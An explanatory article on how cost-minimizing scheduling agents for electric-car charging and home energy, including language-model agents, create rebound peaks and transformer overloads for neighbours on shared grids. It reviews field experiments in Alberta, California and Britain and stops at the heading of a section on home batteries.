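# Side effects of AI scheduling agents on power grids

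## How automated scheduling of electricity use affects people who share the grid

A scheduling agent is software that decides when a device draws power from the electricity grid or supplies power to it. Such agents choose when electric cars charge, buildings heat and batteries trade power, and most aim only to cut the owner's bill. But the owner shares a transformer with neighbours and depends on the same balance of supply and demand as everyone else on the grid. A third party is anyone who shares the grid but did not choose the agent or agree to its effects. Third parties can end up with overloaded equipment, a less stable supply or a higher bill because of choices that made sense for each owner separately.

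### Power, energy and the route to the home

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, usually measured in kilowatts (kW) for household devices. Energy is power added up over time, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A 40-watt bulb left on for five hours uses 0.2 kWh, an example from *Measuring electricity*, a primer by the US Energy Information Administration. A car charger that runs at 7 kW for two hours delivers 14 kWh. Drivers need enough energy in the battery by morning, while wires and transformers have a limit on the power they can carry at any moment. The charger can deliver the same 14 kWh in many different hours, but only some of those hours are harmless to the wires.

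Electricity travels from power plants over high-voltage lines to substations. According to *Smooth Operator?* (Rapson and Shaffer, 2025), a North American substation can supply up to roughly 50,000 customers. Medium-voltage lines called feeders run from the substation, each typically serving 500 to 3,000 customers. Small transformers along the feeders lower the voltage for household use, and each often serves only five or ten homes.

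Electricity is traded separately from its physical delivery. Generators sell electricity on a wholesale market, much of it a day ahead, at a separate price for each hour or quarter-hour. Retailers buy there and resell to homes, often without owning any wires. A network operator runs the local wires and transformers, and a system operator keeps supply and demand in balance across the whole grid. The wholesale price therefore reflects conditions over a wide region, and it can be low because of wind three hundred kilometres away even when a local transformer is already at capacity.

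Every transformer has a rating, the load it can carry continuously without overheating. Its headroom is the unused part of that rating. Exceeding the rating rarely causes an immediate outage, because distribution transformers can carry up to 200% of their rated load for short periods (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*). Sustained or frequent overload heats them, shortens their life and makes failure more likely. The network operator then has to replace them early. Rapson and Shaffer quote a US National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimate that transformers take up to two years to arrive and that their prices rose by 400% to 900% within three years.

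Across the grid as a whole, generators must produce what customers are using at each moment, because the wires store practically no energy. Frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes per second, shows how well supply and demand match. In Britain the target is 50 hertz. *What is frequency?*, by the British system operator NESO, explains that frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. During a heatwave in June 2026, low wind, high demand and a shortage of available gas plants pushed it down to 49.66 hertz. Craig Dyke reports in *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)* that the legal floor is 49.5 hertz and that the operator might have to disconnect customers at 48.8. No customer lost supply. The control room used flexible demand, among other tools, to get through the week, so customers who shift their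 use can steady a grid as well as disturb it.

### Tariffs and the agents that follow them

In demand response, customers change their electricity use because of a price or a payment. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/944* (2019) defines the term to cover customers who act alone or through an aggregator, a company that schedules many customers' devices together.

How much an agent can save by shifting electricity use depends on the tariff. Under a flat tariff, every hour costs the same, so an agent gains nothing by waiting. A time-of-use tariff sets different prices for fixed periods of the day, such as a cheap rate from 22:00 to 06:00. A real-time price follows the hourly or quarter-hourly wholesale price. ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, reported in July 2026 that 7% of household electricity customers had real-time price contracts, while about 52% had fixed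 prices for a fixed term. In the United States, Rapson and Shaffer count 15.6 million customers on some kind of time-varying rate in 2023, up from 4.6 million ten years earlier.

Time-of-use tariffs and real-time prices can both bunch demand together. The price under a time-of-use tariff drops in a single step, and Rapson and Shaffer warn that any rate that jumps at a set time could cause many cars to start charging at once. The result is a rebound peak, a new peak in demand created when many devices move to the same cheap period. Bailey and colleagues measured one among drivers in Alberta and call it a "shadow peak". They expect real-time prices to make these peaks worse, because there are fewer hours at the cheapest prices. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) disputes this, finding much smaller peaks when wholesale prices respond to the charging.

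The simplest scheduling agent is a timer that starts a charger at midnight. An optimizer uses published prices to compute the cheapest schedule that meets the owner's deadlines, and some versions recalculate as forecasts change. A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy by trial and error, without an explicit model of the building or the battery. A language model can take a request in ordinary words, look up prices and a calendar, and put a schedule into effect itself.

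*LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, Moses and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedulers on the same simulated British household, using real half-hourly prices from one archived week. Starting every appliance immediately cost £72.13, and a midnight timer cost £51.27. An optimizer with full knowledge of the week cut the bill to £24.10, and the bills for three language-model agents ranged from £24.63 to £25.00. One week in one household is weak evidence about annual savings, but the optimizer's and agents' bills were less than half the timer's, which gives owners an obvious reason to upgrade.

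More reliable scheduling agents can have a drawback for other people who share the grid, because they make households more likely to use electricity at the same time. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) describes a system in which language-model agents add up the price of every possible time window for a washing machine, dishwasher or car charger and choose the cheapest. Only one of the three models tested managed all three appliances together. Jonah and colleagues later got reliable coordination from one of the models that had failed, mainly by giving it a more structured way to issue commands. Given the same prices, deadline and running time, every agent that does this job correctly chooses the same start time, except when windows tie. Agents that make fewer mistakes therefore remove one source of variation in when neighbours use electricity,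 although differences in deadlines and in how much charge each car needs still spread the load somewhat.

### What the usual objective leaves out

Stripped to essentials, the usual agent solves this problem:

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_t p_t\, x_t\, \Delta$$

Here $p_t$ is the price in period $t$, $x_t$ is the power the home draws and $\Delta$ is the length of the period, so the sum is the electricity bill. The solution must meet the owner's needs, such as charging the car by departure, keeping the rooms warm enough and finishing the dishwasher cycle before breakfast. The version that Jonah and colleagues use also subtracts income from selling solar power, and it caps the combined power of the household's flexible appliances but not the combined power of the homes on the street.

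The load on a shared transformer is

$$L_t = b_t + \sum_i x_{i,t}$$

where $b_t$ is what all the homes use for lighting, cooking and so on, and $x_{i,t}$ is the flexible power that home $i$ draws. The agent in home $i$ controls one term of this sum, and its objective contains neither the other terms nor the transformer's rating. Wear on the transformer costs the agent nothing. The extra reserve that a system operator needs when demand jumps also has no place in the objective. And the agent treats $p_t$ as a given number, although a large enough group of agents moves the price that all customers on real-time tariffs pay. This influence of the agents' own demand on the price they respond to is price feedback.

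In AI safety research, a side effect is a consequence of an agent's actions that its objective leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the shortest path, the robot will probably knock it over, because an objective that covers one aspect of the world implies indifference to the rest. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies an older idea from economics, the externality, to groups of learning agents. In an externality of this kind, someone acts for private benefit and harms people outside the decision without compensating them. The two ideas overlap, but some side effects are helpful. For example, a home battery that stores surplus solar power at noon may relieve a crowded line. Amodei and colleagues also note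 that side effects are not always bad, and they treat avoiding them as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities.

An engineer who tests a scheduling agent in a single home will probably find nothing wrong, because one car charger hardly ever overloads a transformer. By contrast, a test with one robot would reveal that it breaks the vase.

### Ten homes on one transformer

In an example that later sections also use, ten homes share a transformer rated at 30 kW. At night they use 6 kW in total, which leaves 24 kW of headroom. Each home has an electric car and a 7 kW charger, and each car needs 14 kWh, or two hours of charging, between 22:00 and 06:00.

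If all ten chargers start at 22:00, the transformer carries 70 kW for the cars and 6 kW for everything else, which is two and a half times its rating, for two hours. If the cars charge three at a time, the load never exceeds 27 kW and the last car finishes at 06:00. Charging a fourth car at the same time at full power would raise the load to 34 kW, which is above the transformer's rating.

| Load on the transformer | 22:00–00:00 | 00:00–02:00 | 02:00–04:00 | 04:00–06:00 |
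|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten start at 22:00 | 76 kW | 6 kW | 6 kW | 6 kW |
| Three at a time | 27 kW | 27 kW | 27 kW | 13 kW |

The ten cars receive the same 140 kWh in both rows. On a time-of-use tariff with one cheap rate from 22:00 to 06:00, their owners also pay the same, so the 76 kW peak saves them nothing. The peak occurs because every start time between 22:00 and 04:00 is equally cheap, and an agent that picks the first cheap minute will start charging at the same time in every home. With a real-time price, one two-hour window is usually the cheapest, and an owner who moves out of it pays a little more.

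Rapson and Shaffer give about 7 kW as the most common power for a home charger of this type. A transformer limit of 30 kW is generous for ten homes, however, since Bailey and colleagues used limits of 12 to 24 kW for groups of that size, based on typical ratings.

### Overload, imbalance and unfair shares

In the example, the harm is local. The transformer ages, and the network operator pays to replace it, then recovers the money through charges on its customers, including those without a car. The parties best placed to prevent this have little reason to do so. Rapson and Shaffer argue that a retailer that rents the wires at a fixed price gains nothing from reducing the strain on them. Many American utilities that own wires earn a regulated return on what they invest, so they may even prefer to build more.

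Automated scheduling can also disturb the balance between supply and demand across the whole grid. If 100,000 homes run the same software and their 7 kW chargers all start at 22:00, demand rises within moments by 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power-station unit. The system operator can pay to have generators ready if it expects the jump, but an unexpected jump pulls the grid's frequency down. This can happen even when the homes are far apart and no transformer exceeds its rating.

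Software that trades electricity can also unsettle the market. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which a favourable forecast prompts several trading programs to buy, the price rises, other programs follow the trend, and news of the rise brings in more buyers until the price collapses. The paper reports no measurements from a power grid, and the evidence it cites for the scenario comes from oil prices and a 2010 stock-market crash. The scenario also fits car chargers poorly, since a charger that minimizes cost buys less when the price goes up. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists power grids among the places where interacting agents could cause instability, but acknowledges that research on such dynamics has mostly used small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms.

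Even when the equipment is safe and the frequency steady, automated scheduling can leave some people with more of the cost or discomfort than others. In the schedule with three cars at a time, nine cars are ready by 04:00 and the tenth is not ready until 06:00. If the tenth car's owner is called to work at 05:00, the car will not be ready, even though the schedule has protected the transformer. Similarly, when software controls the heating or cooling of many buildings under a shared limit, some people sit in colder or hotter rooms than others. Even the direction of the financial effect can be unclear. *How Do Residential Greenhouse Gas Mitigation Technologies Affect Electricity Prices* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows that in theory electric cars and rooftop solar panels can either raise or lower average retail prices in the short run, so households that adopt neither may lose or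 gain.

### Why correlation decides how large a transformer must be

Planners do not size transformers for the worst case, in which every home draws its maximum at once. They count on diversity, meaning that homes rarely draw their maximum and almost never do so together. Rapson and Shaffer calculate the worst case for ten American homes with large modern connections. Each could draw at most 38.4 kilovolt-amperes (a unit close to the kilowatt for this purpose), so the transformer would have to carry 384.

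Bailey and colleagues express it with a rule that Marcel Boiteux and Paul Stasi published in 1964. The capacity $q_T$ that a transformer needs is

$$q_T = \bar q + \lambda\sigma$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of the collective demands it may face, $\sigma$ measures how much that collective demand varies, and $\lambda$ is a safety margin. Written in terms of the individual homes, the rule becomes

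$$q_T = \sum_i \left(\bar q_i + \lambda K_i \sigma_i\right)$$

The new quantity, $K_i$, measures how far home $i$'s swings in load coincide with those of the whole group. If $K_i$ is the correlation coefficient between the home's load and the total, one formula follows from the other, because the standard deviation of a total is the sum of its parts' standard deviations, each multiplied by that part's correlation with the total.

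Electric cars raise $\sigma_i$ regardless of when they charge. Bailey and colleagues put an ordinary home's demand at between about 0.5 and 5 kW over a day, and a fast home charger adds 5 to 12 kW. Whether cars also raise $K_i$ depends on when they charge, which scheduling agents decide. For ten identical homes whose loads are unrelated, $K_i$ is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. If their loads rise and fall together, it is 1, and the margin for variation has to be more than three times as large even though no home uses more electricity. Fürst, Chen and colleagues (2021) took a planner's perspective and got a compatible result. Their estimates of a group's peak load improved when they included the average correlation between customers.

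In the ten-home example, the average load over the night is 23.5 kW whether or not the cars charge at the same time. The standard deviation is 30.3 kW if they all start together and about 9.6 kW if each agent picks one of the four two-hour slots at random. With $\lambda$ set to 1 for illustration, the rule gives a transformer size of 54 kW if the cars start together and 33 kW if the agents pick at random. A larger $\lambda$ increases the difference between the two sizes.

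Even 33 kW is more than the transformer has available. With random slots, any given slot has four or more cars 22% of the time, and at least one slot exceeds the limit on about four nights in five. Ten homes are too few for random timing to spread the load evenly. Rapson and Shaffer found the same in real charging data, where the average profile of 100 cars was fairly smooth from day to day but the profiles of groups of ten varied widely. Keeping every night below 30 kW requires some form of coordination, such as managed charging, in which a central program schedules charging within limits set by the drivers.

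Coordination may also not be enough if the cars need more energy than the transformer can supply overnight. The headroom of 24 kW over eight hours is 192 kWh, more than the 140 kWh that the cars need. But the drivers whom Bailey and colleagues studied charged about 22 kWh at home on an average charging day. If all ten cars needed that much on the same night, the total would be 220 kWh, which no schedule could deliver within the transformer's rating. Either the transformer would exceed its limit, or some owners would get less charge by morning than they asked for.

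## Field experiments on car charging in Alberta and California

In the ten-home example, all the chargers start together when a shared cheap rate begins, but a central schedule staggers them. Two field experiments that began in 2023 tested parts of this reasoning on real drivers. In Alberta, a time-of-use reward created a rebound peak, and managed charging avoided it. In California, hardly any of the drivers who were offered managed charging accepted it.

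### Three groups of drivers in Alberta

Bailey and colleagues ran their experiment with FortisAlberta, a network operator, and Optiwatt, an American company whose app monitors and schedules car charging. The experiment enrolled 202 cars through advertising and social media, mostly from towns and suburbs near Edmonton and Calgary. Owners received C$50 for joining and C$100 for staying until the end of 2023. Households in FortisAlberta's territory pay the same price for electricity at every hour, so before the experiment these drivers had no financial reason to charge at night.

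The app recorded ordinary charging from April, and in July the researchers randomly divided the cars into three groups. Nothing changed for the 62 cars in the control group. Owners of 70 cars received a time-of-use reward of 3.5 cents for each kWh they charged at home between 22:00 and 06:00 or between 10:00 and 14:00, which lowered the variable part of their price by about 19%. Owners of the other 70 received 3.5 cents per kWh for home charging at any hour and in return let Optiwatt move their charging times. This reward comes to about C$130 a year for a car with average home charging.

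Few transformers in Alberta serve ten electric cars yet, so the researchers put the cars of each treatment group into random sets of ten and treated each set as if it shared a transformer. They gave each "virtual transformer" a new random capacity between 12 and 24 kW every day. From this capacity they subtracted the typical hourly consumption of ten homes without electric cars, which left enough headroom for one to three chargers at a time. Any charging above the headroom counted as a violation. For example, if the cars drew 10 kWh in an hour with 7 kWh of headroom, the violation was 3 kWh.

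### How the software took turns

In the control and time-of-use groups, the virtual transformers existed only in the analysis. In the managed group, Optiwatt's software used them to decide when each car charged. Drivers entered the charge they wanted and their departure time, and the software assumed 08:30 on weekdays if they entered no departure time. It then charged the cars on each virtual transformer in sequence, so that their combined power stayed within the headroom and every car was ready on time. If no schedule could do both, the software met the drivers' deadlines and let the load exceed the limit.

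Suppose three cars plug in at 18:00, each needs two hours of charging, and there is capacity for only one to charge at a time. The software can charge them one after another and finish at midnight. But if all three drivers want to leave at 21:00, six hours of charging must fit into three, so some of the cars must charge at the same time. A driver in a hurry could also press a "Charge Now" button, giving up that day's reward.

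### A higher peak under the time-of-use reward

The researchers compared each group's change after July with the control group's change over the same months, which removes the effect of the season. The table gives the average excess over the transformer limit. "Peak" means the twelve hours a day without a time-of-use reward.

| Group and hours | Before July (kWh per hour) | Estimated change (kWh per hour) | Change in % |
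|---|---|---|---|
| Time-of-use, peak | 1.10 | −0.77 | −70% |
| Time-of-use, off-peak | 0.72 | +0.96 | +133% |
| Managed, peak | 1.09 | −0.72 | −66% |
| Managed, off-peak | 0.74 | −0.15 | −20% (not statistically significant) |

Drivers with the time-of-use reward charged 54% more in the off-peak hours than before. Violations jumped at 22:00, when the evening reward period began, and the increase remained statistically significant until about 04:00.

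Peak and off-peak hours each make up half the day, so the daily excess under the time-of-use reward rose by roughly 10%, from about 21.9 kWh to 24.1 kWh, which is well within the statistical error. Under managed charging, it fell by almost half, to about 11.5 kWh. The 133% figure is easy to misread as the change in total violations. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) reports in a table of earlier studies that total violations more than doubled, which the estimates do not support.

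The time-of-use reward caused harm mainly by concentrating the overload in fewer hours. Compared with the control group, average maximum demand on a virtual transformer was 24% higher in the time-of-use group and 17% lower in the managed group. These figures do not depend on the capacities the researchers chose, and they correspond most closely to the transformer size in Boiteux and Stasi's rule.

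However, the time-of-use reward was much better at moving demand out of the evening, which matters for power plants and the wholesale market. It cut charging in peak hours by 48%, compared with a statistically insignificant 11% under managed charging. Optiwatt's software protected the transformers mainly by charging cars at different times, often within the same evening. A program could in principle both protect transformers and move demand out of the evening, but Bailey and colleagues did not test one.

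A smaller trial, reported in *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (Ramakrishnan, Hagerty and colleagues, 2026), tested software that minimized wholesale and transmission costs while keeping the load from groups of cars below set limits. The combined peak of the 58 cars, all in Washington State, was 2.2 kW per car without management and 1.5 kW with it. The share of charging between 09:00 and 21:00 on weekdays fell from 31% to 12%. EnergyHub, which sells the software, commissioned the report. The trial had no control group and ran each arrangement for four weeks in turn, so the season may explain part of the difference. The report estimated the peak under a time-of-use tariff, 3.3 kW per car, with a model rather than by observing drivers on such a tariff.

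### How far to trust the Alberta numbers

The experiment had only 21 virtual transformers, one of them with two cars. Standard statistical methods can understate uncertainty when there are so few groups, so Bailey and colleagues repeated the analysis with a resampling method suited to this case. The 95% confidence interval for the off-peak increase under the time-of-use reward was 0.30 to 1.62 kWh per hour, or about 42% to 224% of the earlier level. This is fairly strong evidence that the reward increased off-peak charging, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

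Real neighbours may also be more alike than ten randomly chosen drivers. If they work similar hours, for example, their cars will tend to charge together even without a tariff. Drivers in the control and time-of-use groups had chosen their charging times without regard to the virtual transformers, so the researchers could regroup them afterwards. The researchers tried two ways of grouping cars with similar charging habits. The estimated off-peak increase changed little, from 0.96 kWh to 0.98 kWh in one version and 0.93 kWh in the other.

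The capacities are a bigger problem for the violation figures, because the researchers drew low limits more often than high ones so that the software would have enough to manage. This inflates the kWh above the limit in every group. The off-peak increase was smaller on days with a limit of 20 to 24 kW, but it persisted.

Dropouts are the main weakness in the case for managed charging. Twenty of the 70 managed cars left the experiment, compared with nine in the time-of-use group and three in the control group. Optiwatt's repeated attempts to reach Tesla's system locked owners out, and nine of the twenty left because their owners never completed the password resets needed to reconnect. Excluding these nine, the managed group's dropout rate was 18%, against 13% in the time-of-use group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But drivers who liked the program might have bothered to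 reset their passwords, a possibility Bailey and colleagues take seriously.

To test how much these departures could matter, Bailey and colleagues replaced the data for every car that had left, in all three groups, with the charging records of randomly chosen control cars. With this change, managed charging reduced peak violations by 57% instead of 66%, and its off-peak advantage over the time-of-use reward barely changed. The cars that left also tended to charge at higher power than those that stayed, about 8.6 kW against 7.0 kW in July, so managing them might have helped a transformer most. Drivers who stayed overrode 44 of 5,743 managed charging sessions, or less than 1%.

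The time-of-use result is probably conservative because the reward was small. The gap between peak and off-peak was 3.5 cents, compared with 22 cents in Ontario, and a larger gap would presumably draw more cars into the same hours.

All the drivers in the experiment had volunteered, so although random assignment made the comparison between the groups fair, it could not show how many other drivers would accept managed charging. In December 2023 the researchers offered it to the owners of the 59 cars left in the control group, with a one-time payment of C$0, C$75 or C$150. Of the 35 owners who replied, 34 accepted, and the size of the payment made no visible difference. But these people had already installed the app and kept it for most of a year.

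### An offer to a whole population in California

Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, assigned households to treatments before asking anyone to take part. They worked with Peninsula Clean Energy, a non-profit supplier in San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, that sells electricity over wires owned by Pacific Gas & Electric. They identified electric car owners from vehicle registrations and tariff choices, and divided 12,174 households at random among ten groups.

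Four of these groups, 5,432 households in all, received emails offering managed charging through ev.energy's app. The offers differed only in the monthly payment. Enrollment was 1.0% without a payment, just over 2% at $5 a month, just over 4% at $20 and 4.6% at $40. The $40 payment was about 15% of an average electricity bill. Everyone who enrolled also entered a raffle for $500.

The utility's own report, *PCE EV Managed Charging Pilot Results* (Kobernick, 2025), gives a higher figure for the largest payment, with 62 sign-ups among 585 customers, or 10.6%. Part of the gap probably comes from customers who signed up but never managed to connect their cars to the app. Burlig and colleagues also leave out homes with solar panels, and including them raises their figure to 6.2%. On any of these counts, about nine in ten owners or more did not take part.

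Each time they plugged in, enrolled drivers could let the software schedule the session, but they seldom did. About 20% never used this managed mode but still received their monthly payment. The software seems to have worked when drivers switched it on. Burlig and colleagues compared managed and unmanaged sessions in the same homes and found that managed sessions had almost no charging between 16:00 and 21:00, and much less than unmanaged sessions between midnight and 04:00. They interpret this cautiously because drivers may have used the managed mode mostly on days when they did not need the car soon.

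The reason so few enrolled is less clear. Burlig and colleagues suggest that customers dislike handing over control of their cars or sharing data with the utility. But only 2.1% of another group joined when invited just to have their charging monitored, with the same raffle and no loss of control. Control did have some effect, because unpaid managed charging attracted about half as many households as monitoring, and a payment of $5 a month closed the gap. Kobernick reports that more than half of recipients regularly opened the emails, so unread messages explain only part of the low enrollment.

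Many owners may have had little to gain. Every household in the experiment already had a time-of-use tariff. In Kobernick's survey of participants, 85% of those who charged mainly at home already used a timer or a setting in the car to avoid expensive hours.

### Effect on volunteers and effect on everyone offered

The two experiments measure different things. If an offer changes nothing for the households that turn it down, then

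$$\text{effect per household offered} = \text{share enrolled} \times \text{effect per enrolled household}$$

The intention-to-treat effect is the effect a utility gets when it announces a program. The Alberta experiment estimated the effect of managed charging among people who had already agreed to take part in a study, while the California experiment estimated the effect on everyone who received the offer.

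Burlig and colleagues found no meaningful change in electricity use across the households that received offers. Use appeared to fall slightly in the early morning, but they could rule out a reduction larger than 0.05 kWh per household in any hour then. About 2.3% of households enrolled across the four payment levels. If each enrolled household had cut its use by 2 kWh in the hour after midnight, a very large shift, the average reduction across all households that received offers would have been only 0.046 kWh. The California result is therefore compatible with a strong effect in each enrolled home and does not contradict the Alberta result.

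The Alberta software kept ten cars within a shared limit. The California software scheduled charging based on the driver's deadline, the electricity price, expected solar output and carbon emissions, but not on any transformer's capacity. The California experiment therefore provides good evidence on how many people sign up, but very little on whether managed charging can protect a transformer. If thousands of drivers had enrolled, the software could have moved all their charging into the same hour of cheap, low-carbon electricity.

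Kobernick's figures show how a comparison can mislead if it ignores who volunteers. At 19:00, homes on the default tariff with managed charging used 0.15 kW less than homes that had never been invited, but 0.02 kW more than homes that had joined only for monitoring. The apparent saving arose because households that join such programs already tend to use less electricity and to avoid using it in the evening. Alberta's control group also consisted of volunteers, so its comparison does not have this flaw, but a planner cannot apply its 17% reduction in maximum demand to a city where most drivers have not enrolled.

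San Mateo County is wealthy and has many early buyers of electric cars, so its residents may not be typical. But Burlig and colleagues report that *AI in Charge* (Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, 2026) found similarly low enrolment in Britain, although the drivers who did join seldom overrode the software.

### What neighbours gain when few drivers enrol

In the ten-home example, the transformer can carry only three chargers at once. If every unmanaged car starts charging at 22:00, at least seven of the ten cars must be managed to avoid an overload. At an enrolment rate of 4.6%, the chance that at least two of the ten owners have enrolled is about 7%. If one owner enrols and charges later, the peak falls from 76 kW to 69 kW, which is still 2.3 times the transformer's rating.

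Even much higher enrolment would leave some transformers with too few managed cars. In December 2023, 34 of the 59 owners left in Alberta's control group, or 58%, accepted managed charging. If each household in the example enrolled independently with that probability, only a third of such transformers would have the seven managed cars they need. At 80% enrolment, 88% would.

The example is severe because all ten homes own an electric car and a fast charger. Fewer than half of the participants in Kobernick's report charged at 6 kW or more, and about a third charged at less than 2 kW. On a street with slower chargers or fewer electric cars, a few managed cars could be enough to change the outcome.

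Burlig and colleagues made a similar calculation for 173 feeders in San Mateo County. They assumed that each new charger would draw 7 kW in the feeder's busiest hour unless the utility managed it. If 5% of households added a charger, enrolment of 4.6% would be enough to prevent overload on 56% of the feeders. If 25% of households added one, the same enrolment would be enough on only 9%. Even these figures overstate the benefit of managed charging, because most of the feeders that avoid overload must have had nearly enough spare capacity already. Managing 4.6% of the chargers lets a feeder with room for 100 of them serve about 105.

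In another respect, the calculation is too pessimistic. The median feeder in the data serves about 1,330 customers, whose cars rarely all charge at full power in the same hour. In the Washington trial, the combined peak without management was 2.2 kW per car, less than a third of the 7 kW that Burlig and colleagues assumed. Real feeders could probably accept more cars than the calculation allows before they need any management. Transformers that serve only five or ten homes do not benefit in this way from differences in charging times.

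Larger payments are an expensive way to raise enrolment. At $40 a month, each enrolled household costs $480 a year. Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate the full value of managed charging at $65 to $400 per car per year across several American regions, assuming software that keeps charging within local limits. A utility that pays more than the service saves will recover the difference from its customers, including the neighbours the program should protect. Burlig and colleagues likewise conclude that the benefits in their setting were probably well below the payments needed to attract participants.

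Peninsula Clean Energy did not continue the program. Kobernick reports that the software had smoothed the midnight surge in charging, when timers switch on, but that this mainly helps the company that owns the wires. The supplier wanted to reduce demand in the evening, when clean power is hardest to provide, but most of the people who enrolled had already stopped charging then.

### Payments, defaults and capacity limits

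The usual advice to American utilities is to make their offer to drivers more attractive. ACEEE (2026), an energy-efficiency research organisation, recommends simple messages and strong, recurring payments. It also quotes a software company's advice to stress that drivers can override the schedule at any time. The California program already paid drivers monthly and let them opt out of managed charging for any session, so these features alone are unlikely to bring in most owners.

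Payment could instead depend on what drivers do. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) describes the OptimizEV pilot, in which the price depended on how much flexibility the driver offered. Participants who had time to spare often chose managed sessions, and their cars finished charging nine hours later on average. These drivers had signed up for a pilot, so the result doesn't show how interested the wider population would be. Still, a utility that pays by the session does not pay people who never use the managed mode.

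Burlig and colleagues also propose that owners register high-power home chargers with the network operator, which would then automatically enrol the owners in a program designed around transformer limits. Utilities usually do not know which homes have an electric car, so they cannot make managed charging the default. The Alberta experiment gives the idea some support, because the researchers placed volunteers in the managed group without asking them to choose it, and few used the override. People who had never volunteered for anything might object more often. In a summary of their study, Burlig and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would have to weigh the benefits of a mandate against households' apparent dislike of giving up control.

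Another of their proposals, a capacity subscription, needs no central scheduler. Each household pays for a maximum power draw and must stay within it. In the ten-home example, a subscription of 3 kW per home would leave 2.4 kW for each car after the home's other uses. All ten cars could start at 22:00 without exceeding 30 kW, and each would have its 14 kWh shortly before 04:00. But a driver who needed a quick charge would be limited to 2.4 kW even on a night when the other nine cars were away.

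## Home chargers in Britain: simultaneous charging and the random-delay rule

Drivers in Alberta who were rewarded for charging after 22:00 chose their own charging times and created a rebound peak. British drivers can let an aggregator choose the times, and a trial there found a similar peak when software scheduled each car separately. To reduce simultaneous starts, British law requires new home chargers, by default, to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before they begin charging. The delay helps the system operator by spreading a sudden jump in national demand over several minutes. It does almost nothing for a transformer that serves ten homes, because the cars charge for hours and their charging still overlaps.

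### Real cars on simulated streets

*Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial of 96 British households with electric cars, part of a project led by the network operator Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks. The aggregator was ev.energy, whose app the Californian drivers also used. Each household had its own supplier and tariff. A typical tariff, Octopus Go, was cheapest from 23:30 to 05:30. The software searched for the cheapest times to charge each car and had no data on transformer loads.

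The researchers measured when the 96 homes charged and how much power they drew. The homes were spread across the country's networks, so no single transformer served them all. To estimate the effect if they were neighbours, the researchers fed the charging records into simulations of two local networks, a semi-urban one with 120 homes and an urban one with 205. They varied the penetration of electric cars from 10% to 80%, tried two transformer sizes in each network, and placed the cars close to the transformer, far from it or at random. Homes without a car had the same background load in every run. The results therefore combine measured charging behaviour with simulated transformer loads and voltages.

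At 10% to 20% penetration, charging spread over the off-peak hours and had little effect. From 20% upwards, a distinct new peak appeared at about 01:00. It was about as high as the evening peak at 20% to 30% penetration, and higher at every level above 30%. At its worst, the new peak was 2.4 times the evening peak in the semi-urban network with the smaller transformer, and 4.0 times in the other three combinations of network and transformer. Voltage also dipped in the early morning and became less even across the three phases.

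The peak came about ninety minutes after the typical cheap rate began, in what Samende and colleagues describe as the lowest-priced period in the aggregator's tariff structure. But drivers with six equally cheap hours saved nothing by charging at the peak, as in the ten-home example, and ev.energy could have spread their charging over the whole window without raising their bills.

### How general is the 30% threshold?

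A rough calculation supports the threshold. British planners traditionally allowed for about 2 kW per home at the busiest time, according to Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report for the British system operator. If homes use 0.6 kW each at night, as in the ten-home example, each can add 1.4 kW before the night load reaches the evening peak. A 7 kW charger uses the spare capacity of five homes. The threshold would then be 20% if every car charged at full power at once, and 30% if two thirds of them did.

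The same calculation makes the ratio of 4.0 hard to explain. At 80% penetration, with two thirds of the cars charging, the night load would be about 4.3 kW per home, or 2.2 times the evening peak. Even if every car charged at once, the ratio would be only 3.1. A lower evening peak would raise the ratio, but it would also lower the threshold. Samende and colleagues note that the ratio rises faster above 20% penetration but give no reason. The semi-urban ratio also rises from 2.4 to 4.0 with a larger transformer, which is odd because transformer size does not determine how much the homes draw. The threshold looks more reliable than the largest ratios.

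All twelve combinations of network, transformer and car placement gave a threshold of 30%, which Samende and colleagues take as a sign that the problem could be universal. But every run used charging records from the same 96 homes and the same background load, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. At 80% penetration the urban network has 164 cars, so the simulation must have used some records more than once or scaled them up. Every simulated car also followed the aggregator's schedule. On a real street some drivers plug in and charge immediately, so the night peak would pass the evening peak only at a higher penetration.

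Studies of time-of-use tariffs elsewhere have found a lower threshold. *The overlooked price feedback* lists a simulation of 400 Massachusetts households by Turk and colleagues (2025), in which the new peak exceeded the old one at 15% penetration. In a simulation of 50 Auckland households by Kamana-Williams and colleagues (2025), this happened once 20% took part.

The size of the peak also depends on how often people charge. Unterluggauer and colleagues (2022) simulated a fully electric car fleet in Frederiksberg, Denmark, with home charging delayed until midnight. Total peak load rose by less than 32% if the cars charged only on some days, about the same as without control. If they all charged every day or on the same day, it rose by 183% to 215%. Delayed charging could therefore seem safe on ordinary nights and still cause a much higher peak on the night before a holiday, when far more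 cars than usual need a full battery.

Charging in the evening would not be a better choice. Metcalfe and colleagues found that a British tariff with automated charging cut household demand in peak hours by 42%. *The overlooked price feedback* also lists a study by Ademulegun and colleagues (2026) of 5,620 transformers in Northern Ireland. With one electric car per household, off-peak charging reduced the share of transformers needing an upgrade from 67% to 52%. But the study did not model when charging starts within the off-peak hours, so it could not have detected a rebound peak.

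### Home batteries at two in the morning

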